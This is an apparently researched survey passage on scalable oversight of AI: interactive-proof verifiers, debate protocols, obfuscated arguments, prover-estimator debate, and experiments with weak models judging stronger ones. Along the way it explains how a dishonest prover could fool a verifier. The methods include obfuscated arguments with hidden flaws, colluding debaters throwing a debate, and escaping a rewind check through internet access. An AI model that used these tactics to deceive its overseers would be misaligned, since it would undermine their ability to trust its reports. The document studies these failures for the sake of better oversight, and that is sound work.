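These figures assume that an honest system always reports what the lawyer would say. In the theory it can, because the prover has unlimited access to the oracle. In practice the system would have to predict the lawyer's opinions, since asking the lawyer for all 1,000 would defeat the purpose. If it predicts 98% of them correctly, its verdict is still right, because 2% is well within the tolerance. But a verifier that rejects if any of 59 checks shows a mismatch will reject this honest system about 70% of the time.

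The verifier can allow a few mismatches, but then has to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 5% one. That takes around 400 checks for 95% confidence in both directions, which saves relatively little work if there are 1,000 clauses but almost all of it if there are a million.

### Other ways to use a single prover

Chen and colleagues also considered oracles whose answers come from a low-degree polynomial. In this case the computation doesn't have to be robust, and the verifier needs to ask only one question. Suppose the correct answer to question x is the remainder when 7x is divided by 101, and a computation needs ten such answers. The prover commits to a straight line that is supposed to give all ten. If it commits to any line other than 7X, the two lines agree at one point at most, so the verifier can detect the wrong line with probability at least 100/101 by asking about a random number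 from 0 to 100.

But the random number usually won't be one of the ten original questions, and the protocol assumes the oracle can answer it anyway. A lawyer can't, for the same reason they can't evaluate J(7, 10). The method suits databases better, because a trusted party that holds all the entries can calculate the value at any point. Chen and colleagues see the method as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

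Guan and colleagues kept the requirement of robustness but replaced the hash. If the verifier controls the computer that runs the AI system, it can save a copy of the system's state once the list is fixed, ask about one entry, restore the saved copy, and ask about another. The system can't adapt its second answer to the first question, because restoring the copy erases all trace of that question. Soundness then holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues think this is valuable because AI is increasing scrutiny of the unproven assumptions behind cryptography. The guarantee fails, however, if the system can store information somewhere the verifier doesn't restore, so a system with internet access might be able to cheat.

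In a test of the method, a program played the judge. It guessed a handwritten digit from six pixels and was right 59.4% of the time. The computation collected its guesses on many random sets of six pixels from the same image and accepted a digit if more than half agreed on it. As the number of guesses grew from 256 to about 67 million, the verifier's median number of questions stayed between 74 and 80, and its chance of accepting a false result was less than one in a trillion.

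This confirms that the number of questions needn't grow with the task, but it was an easy case. In the typical image, at least about 80% of the guesses favoured the right digit. A verifier could have sampled about 115 guesses and taken the majority, with the same small chance of error and no prover. The prover would matter more if the rule for combining the judgements took a lot of computation to apply.

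The experiment also used only images for which the vote was clearly lopsided, which the researchers determined by looking at all the guesses. A supervisor can't do that. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and passes when at least half of them favour the client. If 900 do, it takes 401 false judgements to reverse the verdict, but if exactly 500 do, one is enough. The same rule can therefore tolerate hundreds of errors on one contract and none on another, and the verifier may not know which kind of contract it has.

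Chiesa and colleagues avoid the need for robustness by having the judge sign each opinion digitally. The AI system proves that it holds a signed opinion on every clause and that together they support the verdict. Since it can't forge a signature, even one faked opinion would be exposed, and the verifier doesn't have to ask the judge anything. But the lawyer must first read all 1,000 clauses. Signatures save effort when many people rely on the same opinions, but they don't reduce the amount of judging, and everyone has to trust the lawyer to sign honestly and keep the signing key safe.

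In the table, statistical soundness means that even a prover with unlimited computing power has only a small chance of getting a false claim accepted. Computational soundness guarantees this only against provers that can't break the cryptography.

| Protocol | What it requires | Verifier's questions to the judge | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, all questions fixed in advance | Robust computation | Proportional to 1/ε | Statistical |
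| Chen and colleagues, questions in d dependent stages | Robust computation | Roughly proportional to d/ε | Statistical |
| Chen and colleagues, with a hash | Robust computation | Proportional to 1/ε | Computational |
| Chen and colleagues, low-degree oracle | Judge who can answer at any point of the field | 1 | Computational |
| Guan and colleagues | Robust computation and a prover the verifier can rewind | Proportional to 1/ε | Statistical |
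| Chiesa and colleagues | Judge who signs every opinion | 0 | Computational |

For a fragile contract with an unsigned list, the main alternative is to add a second prover. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that the judge of a debate may need to inspect only about log n bits, even when the answer depends on all n inputs.

### Are safety questions robust?

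Chen and colleagues think it natural to assume that tasks are often robust to a few mistaken judgements. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that depends on every judgement being right wouldn't mean much. They also suggest that people could make many tasks robust by rephrasing a question or by asking several judges and taking the majority answer. They leave open which realistic tasks meet their definition.

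Redundancy works well against accidental errors but much less well against a prover that chooses where to lie. Suppose that five lawyers judge each of the 1,000 clauses, which makes 5,000 judgements. To hide one bad clause, the AI system has to misreport only three of them, or 0.06%. With 101 lawyers per clause it has to misreport 51 out of 101,000, or 0.05%. The proportion never gets anywhere near 5%, so a few dozen random checks will almost certainly miss the lie. (And if the lawyers share a bias, asking more of them won't correct it.)

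The PCP theorem solves this problem for formal proofs by spreading any error through the whole text. The method depends on algebra, and nobody knows how to do the same with a set of opinions. AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* lists a version of this as an open problem. The goal is to find theorems that would turn fragile arguments in natural language into stable ones, as error correction lets computers with unreliable parts work reliably.

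In the same agenda, AISI is less hopeful than Chen and colleagues about how common robustness is, and expects most practical computations to have at least one unstable point. For example, someone may have to spell out what a vague request means before gathering evidence about it, and a mistake there could ruin everything that follows. If people knew which 20 clauses of a contract were critical, they could read all 20 and sample the rest, for a total of 79 checks. But AISI considers it unrealistic to assume that everyone knows where such points are in a natural-language argument.

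Whether the proofs survive seems to depend on whether the question is about typical behaviour or the worst case. The question "Does this system give sound medical advice at least 90% of the time?" is fairly robust if the true figure is 97%, because a false report would have to misstate many judgements. The question "Does this program contain a backdoor?" is maximally fragile. Many of the questions that worry safety researchers most are of this second kind, because they concern a single hidden flaw or disastrous action.

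Repetition helps with some of these. If an AI system slips one bad clause into every contract, a lawyer who reads 59 clauses in each has a 5.9% chance of finding it in any one contract, but about a 95% chance of finding at least one after 50 contracts. That could be enough to deter or correct a system when people can undo the damage from the bad clauses the lawyer missed.

Even a robust task needs a written rule for turning judgements into a verdict. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their verifier has a full description of the computation and lacks only the computing power to carry it out. They leave tasks that people don't know how to do themselves for future work. The contract's rule might require every clause to be acceptable when read alone. But two acceptable clauses can contradict each other, and 1,000 clauses form 499,500 pairs. If whoever wrote the rule forgot about pairs, the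 lawyer could read every clause, agree with every judgement, and still approve a contract that contradicts itself.

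## Can two competing provers replace the missing formula?

If one bad clause makes a contract unacceptable, a lawyer who checks clauses at random has to read nearly all of them. A second AI system that had read the contract could point out the bad one. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems by having them compete in this way.

In a debate, two provers each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which of them made the most useful true statement. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. The debates are mainly for training, and afterwards a system can answer without debating.

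Suppose someone asks two debaters, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never has to compare every destination's beaches, prices and weather. If both debaters always make their best reply, the line of argument they follow is evidence about the lines they left out. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go can't tell whether a move is good, but can watch two experts play on from it and count the score.

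Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

### A formula as a game

Debate reaches PSPACE because the statements that define the class alternate between "there is" and "for every", and two players can take turns choosing the values, one for each "there is" and the other for each "for every". PSPACE contains questions about who can force a win at Hex for much the same reason.

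Suppose that a tenancy clause can require the landlord to give a day's notice (x = 1) or not (x = 0), and that on the day of a visit a pipe may have burst (y = 1) or not (y = 0). The lawyer objects to a visit without notice when nothing is wrong, and also to a day's delay when a pipe has burst, but accepts the other two combinations. Alice claims that some version of the clause is acceptable whatever happens:

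*There is an x such that, for every y, J(x, y) is "yes".*

Alice chooses x, because the claim says that a suitable x exists. Bob chooses y, because one bad y is enough to refute "for every". If Alice chooses notice, Bob chooses the burst pipe, and if she chooses no notice, he chooses an ordinary day. The lawyer says "no" either way, so Alice loses, as she should, because the claim is false. If the lawyer didn't mind the delay, Alice could choose notice and win whatever Bob did.

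Irving and colleagues show how the range of questions a judge can answer grows with the number of turns. A polynomial-time judge working alone can answer questions in P. With one statement from Alice, the judge can answer questions in NP, because the statement can be a certificate. A reply from Bob adds a "for every" quantifier to the questions the judge can answer, and each later turn adds another quantifier. With polynomially many turns, the judge can answer every question in PSPACE, provided both sides play as well as possible.

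Unlike sumcheck, a debate ends with every variable set to true or false, so the verifier asks the lawyer only one question, about a real clause in a real situation, even when there are 300 variables. The argument doesn't depend on how the lawyer decides, so it works with any oracle.

So a second prover can replace the formula for J. Somebody still has to write the rest of the statement, which specifies what x and y can be and how the lawyer's answer decides the outcome.

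### Narrowing a lie down

Debate can also handle counting. Suppose Alice claims there are seven prime numbers below 16, when there are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13.

1. Alice has to split the total, and says that there are four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob says that the second number is wrong.
2. Alice says that there is one prime from 8 to 11 and that there are two from 12 to 15. Bob again disputes the second number.
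3. Alice says that there is one from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. Bob disputes the last one.
4. Alice has to say which of 14 and 15 is prime, and chooses 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

Counting the primes with up to 300 digits would take about 1,000 rounds like these. The judge would only have to add, subtract and test one number. But Bob has to know in every round which half contains the false count, and the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues mention would need roughly 10¹⁵⁰ steps. They call their results from complexity theory "analogies only", because they don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

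### One question about a thousand clauses

Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked in 2023 what debate could do if the honest side had to run in polynomial time. Their main protocols use cross-examination, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues had introduced in *Writeup* in 2020. Each debater can question separate copies of the other, and a copy doesn't know what the other copies were asked. A debater therefore can't change its story to suit the opponent's questions, and has to commit to an argument that may be far too long for the judge to read. With computationally unlimited debaters, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates that may be exponentially long.

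With provers of limited power, a debate about the contract would go like this:

1. Alice writes out the whole check, with a judgement on every clause and the steps that combine them into a verdict.
2. Bob names one step that is supposed to be wrong, such as the judgement on clause 618.
3. The verifier looks only at that step, and asks the lawyer about clause 618.

If Alice has misjudged that clause, one question exposes the error, whereas it would take 950 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding it. If every step is right, Bob loses whichever step he names.

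The theorem covers any computation of T steps that uses a human judge's answers to questions of length l. Each honest prover needs time proportional to T log T, which is little more than the computation itself takes. The verifier needs time proportional to l log T and a constant number of human judgements, however large T is. The theorem holds even if the dishonest prover has unlimited computing power. Without cross-examination, the provers can repeatedly halve the computation, as in the prime-counting debate, but the verifier's time then also depends on how much memory the computation uses.

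The question may also ask Alice to find something, such as a plan for a study. Alice then announces the plan first, and the provers debate whether it passes the check. As in NP, the judge does not need the insight required to find the plan. The judge only has to be able to judge one step.

In February 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measured the verifier's work by the number of bits it reads. The verifier must read about ten bits to learn that Bob named clause 618 out of 1,000. For a computation written as a circuit with s operations, they prove that log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. Bob's pointer to an operation takes log₂ s bits, and the other three bits are the values Alice gave for that operation's result and its two inputs. For a million operations, the total is about 23 bits.

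Their bound of about log n bits for an input of length n covers every problem that debate can decide efficiently. The protocol achieves this by having Alice write out the calculation that the verifier would have done and Bob name a mistake in it. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, no protocol can do much better, and letting the verifier make random choices saves at most about three bits. These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. The paper leaves open how the figures change when the protocol has to consult human values.

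### When judges disagree

The contract protocol also assumes that the lawyer would always give the same answer. For judgements that vary, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 paper has Alice state a probability. In one example, a researcher asks for a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and wants any study with a clear flaw in its methods left out. Alice leaves one out and says three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, the verifier surveys people, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

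Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long computation. The theorem therefore also requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if no judgement's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final verdict changes by less than K times δ. The number of human judgements is then proportional to K², and the provers' time to K²T log T.

The contract fails if any of its 1,000 clauses is bad. It is certain to pass if every lawyer would accept every clause, but it passes only about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) if each clause has a 99.9% chance of acceptance. A change of 0.1 percentage points in each judgement therefore changes the contract's chance of passing by 63 points, so K is at least 630. K² is then at least about 400,000, and having a lawyer read all 1,000 clauses would take far less work. Random judgements bring back the problem with fragile tasks that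 debate seemed to have solved.

The theorem is most useful for robust tasks, where K can stay small however long the computation gets. Even then, the constants in the published proof are so large that the verifier would sample the disputed judgement about 20 million times when K is 1. The result shows how the verifier's work grows, but it isn't a practical estimate of how much work is needed.

### What Bob has to know

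Bob can name clause 618 only after working out what the lawyer would say about all 1,000 clauses. As with a single prover, in theory the provers can query the oracle freely, but real systems would have to predict the lawyer's opinions, and a lawyer would answer only the verifier's question.

Chiesa and colleagues show that a debate with an efficient honest opponent collapses into a proof with a single prover. The verifier can run Bob's program itself, but then it has to ask the lawyer every question the program asks, possibly all 1,000. (They use the collapse to extend their result about the secret molecule to debates.) So a second prover moves nearly all of the judging to a system that can imitate the lawyer, without reducing the total amount of judging.

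That system also has to be trying to win. If Alice and Bob both preferred a bad contract to pass, Bob could dispute a good clause and lose on purpose. The theorems assume opposed interests, and whoever trains the systems has to create them. Training also has to find good strategies, and the theorems don't guarantee that it will. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theories of AI supervision should centre on learning. It criticises earlier work for assuming that the question already belongs to a known complexity class.

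The lawyer has to be right about small questions, too. Suppose all 1,000 clauses are sound but the lawyer would wrongly reject one of them. If Bob can predict that mistake, he can name the clause and defeat an honest Alice. A check of 59 random clauses would include that clause only 5.9% of the time. An adversary who chooses the question can therefore win by exploiting even a judge's rarest mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work with judges who are wrong about some questions.

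### Intuition with no short explanation

Alice also has to write out an argument in steps that people can judge. This may be impossible in practice if the AI system reached the answer some other way. For example, a system trained on ten million court cases might predict that a clause will lead to a lawsuit. A lawyer could perhaps confirm this by reading the cases, but Alice can't list millions of comparisons for every clause.

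*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, models this situation with two oracles, one representing human judgement and the other the machine's intuition. Each answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The machine's oracle includes all the knowledge in the human one, and more. The post crucially assumes that people could replace each of the machine's answers with a longer series of steps that they can judge.

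We can expect such steps to exist because human judgement and machine reasoning are both computations. If any reasonable computer can imitate any other with only a polynomial slowdown, people could in principle follow the machine's reasoning in polynomially more steps. But a polynomial can be very large. If t machine steps took t¹⁰⁰ human steps, ten machine steps would take a person 10¹⁰⁰ steps.

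Alice and Bob might avoid writing all this out by explaining only the part they disagree about. Suppose the machine needs 1,000 steps and each would take 1,000 human-sized steps to explain, so the full explanation has a million steps. Instead, Alice writes the 1,000 machine steps, Bob disputes one, and Alice explains only that one in 1,000 smaller steps. Bob then disputes one of the smaller steps, and a person checks it. Alice has written 2,000 steps, and the saving grows with each further level of detail.

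This is called recursive debate. It would answer a serious worry about machine insight, because people could check a conclusion they had no concepts for, as long as the machine could explain any part of it on request. It works only if Bob can tell which part is wrong.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often make this impossible by building what they call an obfuscated argument. Both sides know the argument is wrong somewhere, but neither can find the mistake.

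Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit challenge number that nobody has factored. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal a factor. Suppose that Alice claims it is prime, and argues:

1. It has no prime factor below some number X.
2. It has no prime factor of X or more, other than itself.

Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to know something about the factors to say which. If he guesses, Alice splits the range again, and he has to guess again. The smaller factor could be anywhere up to about 2¹⁰²⁴, so Bob would need around 1,024 correct guesses in a row to reach it. Alice can lie without knowing the factors either, so lying is much easier for her than refuting the lie is for Bob.

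Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this argument to fool anyone for long, because a judge can learn that factors are hard to find and stop treating Bob's silence as evidence. They worried more about debates between people about physics problems, where they saw no clear way to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones.

The liar can build an argument by picking a subclaim that is probably true if the liar's answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The liar argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the liar has assumed enough falsehoods to support almost any conclusion, without knowing which assumptions are false.

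An honest argument can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano show two honest arguments about physics that already had around 30 points when less than half written. For the honest side to win, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single point, a requirement they thought was probably unreasonable. If an argument has 60 steps and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 55%. So Bob can truthfully say that there may well be a mistake somewhere, even if there isn't one.

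If the rules require Bob to find the mistake to win, obfuscated arguments succeed, but if he can win by saying that a mistake is likely, he can defeat any long honest argument.

Limiting the debaters to polynomial time greatly weakens debate's guarantee. Barnes and Christiano conclude that the judge can then trust only conclusions in MA, the version of NP in which the verifier may make random choices. The move from NP to PSPACE needed debaters who could always find the flaw. With realistic debaters, a second prover can still save a great deal of human reading, but the questions it can settle are roughly those for which someone could have written out a complete proof.

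### Asking the liar a question with a known answer

One possible remedy is for Bob to show that Alice is only pretending to know. He could multiply two secret primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice which ranges contain a factor of the result. If the copy says that none do, Bob can refute it by producing the primes. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* calls such a question a trapdoor instance. The method works only if Alice can't tell a trapdoor instance from a real question.

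A reader of the post objected that the copy could just say "I don't know". One of the authors replied that this would count against Alice only if Bob's question was about as hard as the original, and that they didn't know how to make that idea precise.

For some problems, Bob can't make such a question. One example is finding an addition to a given text that makes its hash equal a fixed value. Making an example with a known answer is then as hard as solving one. If the target can vary, Bob can choose the text and the addition, compute the hash, and set that as the target. Nobody has found a general rule for when the remedy works.

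### Letting Bob be unsure

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a different protocol in which Bob doesn't have to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, breaks the claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice gets a larger reward the further off Bob's estimate is, and a penalty if she gets the direction wrong.

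Suppose Alice divides a false claim into 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 1% chance of being false. The subclaim Alice picks will almost certainly be true, so Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point and Alice earns almost nothing. To earn more, she would have to know where the mistake is, so under these rules she no longer benefits from an obfuscated argument whose flaw she can't find either.

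Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every strategy Alice might use, Bob has one that keeps Alice from gaining by lying, on average over the questions. Bob's strategy takes computation comparable to Alice's, but only if Alice divides each claim into a few subclaims. The computation Bob needs includes a factor of 4 to the power of the number of subclaims, which is about a million for ten subclaims and about a trillion for twenty. The proof also constructs Bob's strategy using the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. It therefore shows that a suitable strategy exists, but Bob would have to find it through training.

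### The honest arguments that lose

The new rules let Bob defeat some honest arguments. Suppose that 100 subclaims are all true and the conclusion needs every one of them. A dishonest Bob gives each a 99% chance. Each estimate is off by only one percentage point, so Alice has little to attack. But if the estimates are independent, they imply only about a 37% chance that the conclusion is true.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. If no subclaim's probability changes by more than ε, the probability of the conclusion must change by less than ρε, where ρ is below 1. A majority vote can meet this condition when most of the votes agree, but a long argument in which every step matters can't.

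Prover-estimator debate needs stability for completeness but not for soundness. If Alice's argument is unstable, an honest Bob can still defeat a false claim, but Alice may lose even when she is honest. This is a reasonable way to fail because it is safe, but it means the protocol gives little help with a claim such as "none of these 1,000 clauses is bad".

People can sometimes make an unstable argument stable by finding many pieces of evidence for each subclaim and taking a majority vote. But soundness then depends on the pieces being independent, which the protocol can't check. The guarantee also holds only on average, so even a well-trained Alice may be wrong about some questions, and the judge may not find out which.

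### How much can any debate save?

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) removed the restriction to averages. In its protocol, Alice again divides a claim into subclaims, but now she must say which are true. Bob can then either show that the conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes, in which case Alice loses at once, or pick a subclaim at random for the next round.

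For example, Alice might say that most of the 99 published papers in some field support a claim, because 66 of them do. A majority is 50, so if most papers don't support the claim, at least 17 of the 66 must be misreported. In that case, Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false report by picking one of the 66 at random, without knowing which are false. If Alice instead says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, one false report could change the result. Bob points this out and Alice loses, even if her count is correct.

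Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number from complexity theory called fractional block sensitivity. It is about 4 when two thirds of the papers agree, 50 when the majority is as narrow as possible, and 1,000 when all 1,000 clauses must be good. If this number is at most ρ at each of d levels, one run of the debate catches a lie with probability at least 1 in ρᵈ. With three levels, 99 subclaims per claim, and ρ = 4, that is 1 in 64. A judge who answers one question in each of 191 debates therefore has at least a 95% chance of catching a lie, whereas checking every subclaim at the bottom level would take 970,299 questions.

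The new protocol's guarantee holds for every individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy could depend on Alice's. These are improvements, but the new protocol works for the same kind of problem and still requires honest arguments to be insensitive to small errors.

Li and colleagues also prove that this limit is hard to avoid. A protocol that can use human judgement only as a black box needs a number of questions roughly proportional to ρᵈ to catch a lie reliably. For the fragile contract, ρ is 1,000 and d is 1, so such a protocol saves no questions.

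This is consistent with the 2023 protocol, in which the lawyer answered a single question about the same contract, because the two theorems count different things. The 2026 theorem treats Bob and the judge as one checker and counts every question that either of them asks. The 2023 count leaves out the lawyer's opinions of all 1,000 clauses, which Bob had already worked out. A lone bad clause is therefore still a good case for debate if Bob can read the whole contract and predict the lawyer's opinions accurately. But ten levels of 99 subclaims would produce about 9 × 10¹⁹ points at the bottom, too many for any Bob to go through. At ρ = 4, the newer protocol would need millions of debates.

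Li and colleagues argue that people should distrust any conclusion that rests on human judgement and could change because of one small mistake. That is sensible advice for reviews of scientific literature, but a supervisor who asks whether a program has a backdoor can't reject the question because one small mistake could change the answer. Li and colleagues think further progress depends on giving up the black-box assumption.

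All of these protocols also need an argument that honest provers can divide into parts. The system that has read ten million court cases may be right that a clause will cause a lawsuit, but if Alice can't break that prediction into claims that someone can check, Bob has nothing to dispute. Barnes and Christiano suggest that people would then need some reason to trust what the system has learned from its data. They could, for example, compare its earlier predictions with the lawsuits that followed. That would be evidence about how reliable the system usually is, but people would still be accepting its prediction about this clause on trust.

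## Do trained models check answers they could not produce?

The theorems about debate assume that honest provers play well and that the judge answers small questions correctly. Researchers have tested trained models as provers and judges, comparing the results with known answers.

Sumcheck's soundness theorem limits the chance of accepting a false count, whoever the prover is, but nobody can prove a similar limit for a neural network trained to tell good solutions from bad ones. Researchers know the network's error rate only for the provers they have tried, and a new prover may make mistakes the network has never seen.

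A verifier's high score doesn't show that checking is easier than solving, because a verifier that could solve every problem itself would score well without needing a prover. So we need to know whether a verifier does better with a prover than alone, and how much its checking depends on its own ability to solve the problem.

### Fifteen models marking one another's work

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o and 14 smaller, openly available models mark one another's answers. The questions came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college exam questions and 901 reasoning problems. Each model attempted each problem 64 times, and the researchers measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models got it right. Each model then judged a sample of right and wrong answers, reasoning in writing before each verdict and without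 seeing the answer key.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers a verifier accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. A verifier that accepts everything scores 50%.

Overall, models that solved more problems were also better at checking. On problems that the models solved 40–50% of the time, checking ability rose almost linearly with solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, which the models solved 10–30% of the time, balanced accuracy rose slightly with solving ability and then levelled off at about 65%. On hard exam questions and reasoning problems, better solvers were hardly any better at checking, and on the reasoning problems the verifiers did worse than chance.

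A model could score 65% at checking answers to hard problems just by solving some of the problems itself. Suppose it accepts only answers that match its own. If it solves a fraction s of the problems, it accepts roughly a fraction s of the right answers and rejects at most all of the wrong ones, so its score is at most about (1 + s)/2. A model that solves 30% of the problems could therefore reach 65% without any separate ability to check. For a model that solves 15%, the limit is about 57.5%, so a score of 65% would suggest some separate ability to check.

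Zhou and colleagues' case studies suggest that verifiers often solve the problem again themselves, like V′ in Kosoy's argument, and then compare solutions. That would explain why the models accepted fewer correct answers as problems got harder, since a verifier whose own solution is wrong will reject a correct one.

### Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to catch

The verifiers missed far more of the mistakes made by strong models than by weak ones. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the largest open models in the study, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. In the examples Zhou and colleagues examined, weak models' solutions contradicted themselves, while strong models' solutions contained an early mistake, such as a missed case, followed by reasoning consistent with it.

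Suppose a weak model gets 40 answers in 100 wrong and a strong one gets 10 wrong. At those rejection rates, about 13 of the weak model's mistakes and about 8 of the strong model's get past the verifier. The strong model makes a quarter as many mistakes, but about two thirds as many reach the user. These mistakes were accidental, and nobody had trained the models to hide them.

When the answers came from strong models, using GPT-4o as the verifier improved the results only slightly more than using Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker verifier. These models are old, but Zhou and colleagues saw the same effect of generator strength in tests with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

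### Other reasons why checking might look easier

*The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that researchers use "generation-verification gap" for several things, including the computational gap behind P and NP and the gap between recalling a fact and recognising it, as when someone can't remember a name but can pick it from a list. A written answer is also much longer than a verdict of true or false, so it gives a model more chances to go wrong. A model can therefore be better at checking than at answering for reasons that complexity theory doesn't address.

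The comparison also depends on how researchers score the two tasks. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), human annotators marked each step of three models' solutions to open-ended mathematics problems, and each model then marked its own steps. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. But a model that approved every step would get the same score on both tasks, so the result shows only that the models did better than blanket approval, which takes little skill at checking. If 70 steps in 100 are right, approving everything scores 70%, and catching only five of the 30 mistakes, with no false alarms, scores 75%.

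*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) compares training a model to solve problems with training it to judge its own solutions to the same problems. If learning to judge improves solving, as the title states, then checking and solving partly overlap.

### Giving a weak judge a critic

The 2018 proposal for debate included a small experiment with handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that could see only six pixels of an image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, two programs that saw the whole image took turns revealing three pixels each, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The honest program won 88.9% of the time when its opponent had to name a digit in advance, and 74.4% when its opponent didn't.

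The judge did better with debaters than alone. But it lacked information, not ability, and neither debater could lie about a pixel. In many later experiments, the judge similarly lacked information, because the debaters could read a passage that was hidden from it.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested judges that could see everything but were less capable than the debaters. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it. The same model, acting as a critic, then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. For comparison, the judge also heard the proposer without a critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark.

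The last column of the table shows how many points the critic added to the judge's macro-F1. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones.

| Task | Strong model (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt |
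| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 |

As a judge, Gemini 3 Flash gained 14 points from the critic, even though it could solve only about one puzzle in eight itself. Another judge, gpt-oss-20B, could solve most of its problems and gained almost nothing. These results are some of the best evidence that a judge can benefit from help on problems it can't solve.

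The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. When gpt-oss-20B judged correctly without a critic, it had done its own checking 67–82% of the time. With a critic, that fell to 16–31%, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic had said. Elasky and colleagues treat these two conditions as a hypothesis because they had only five pairings.

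Where the critic helped, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's own, so taking the critic's verdict without a judge would have given much the same result. A judge is supposed to protect people from a critic that lies, but these critics were free to agree with a right answer, and nobody had trained them to mislead. The experiment shows that a weak model can often use an honest expert's opinion, but it doesn't test whether it can keep the expert honest.

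A single critique was enough, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference to the verdicts. Debate theory, by contrast, relies mainly on repeated rounds, though, and more rounds might still be useful in training.

Assigning the stronger model an answer to defend can make checking less reliable. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes experiments in which a single model advised judges by arguing for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges were less accurate with this adviser than with two opposed debaters. When the advisers were people, many of the judges' errors occurred because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.

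### Questioning a stronger model

A weaker model can also question a stronger one directly, as in an interactive proof. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered multiple-choice questions and supported each answer with three to five separate claims. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, picked the claim it found most doubtful and asked about it. It could then ask more questions, accept the answer or reject it. Neither model had special training for this.

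On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 77% of the answers without any changes by Sonnet. Of these, 84.2% were right, compared with 52.2% of the rest. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, the accepted answers were right less often than the others (15.2% compared with about 22%). Sedoc and colleagues think that Haiku challenged claims it vaguely recognised and accepted those it couldn't assess at all.

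A verifier can find a mistake in reasoning, such as a wrong sign in a chemical derivation, by checking how one step follows from another, even if it doesn't know the answer. But if the prover confidently states a false fact, the verifier has to know something about the subject to challenge it. On the chemistry questions in GPQA, the small model GPT-5.4-mini accepted only about 15 of 93 answers from the larger GPT-5.4. All of those were right, so the check was sound on this small sample, but it was very incomplete because more than half of the answers it didn't accept were also right.

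A simpler alternative to the questioning uses no verifier and accepts an answer only if Sonnet gives it consistently. When the researchers asked Sonnet each question eight times, it gave the same answer every time on 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were right, compared with 84.2% of the answers that Haiku accepted. Haiku's check still added some information, because it rejected eight of the 12 wrong answers that Sonnet repeated every time.

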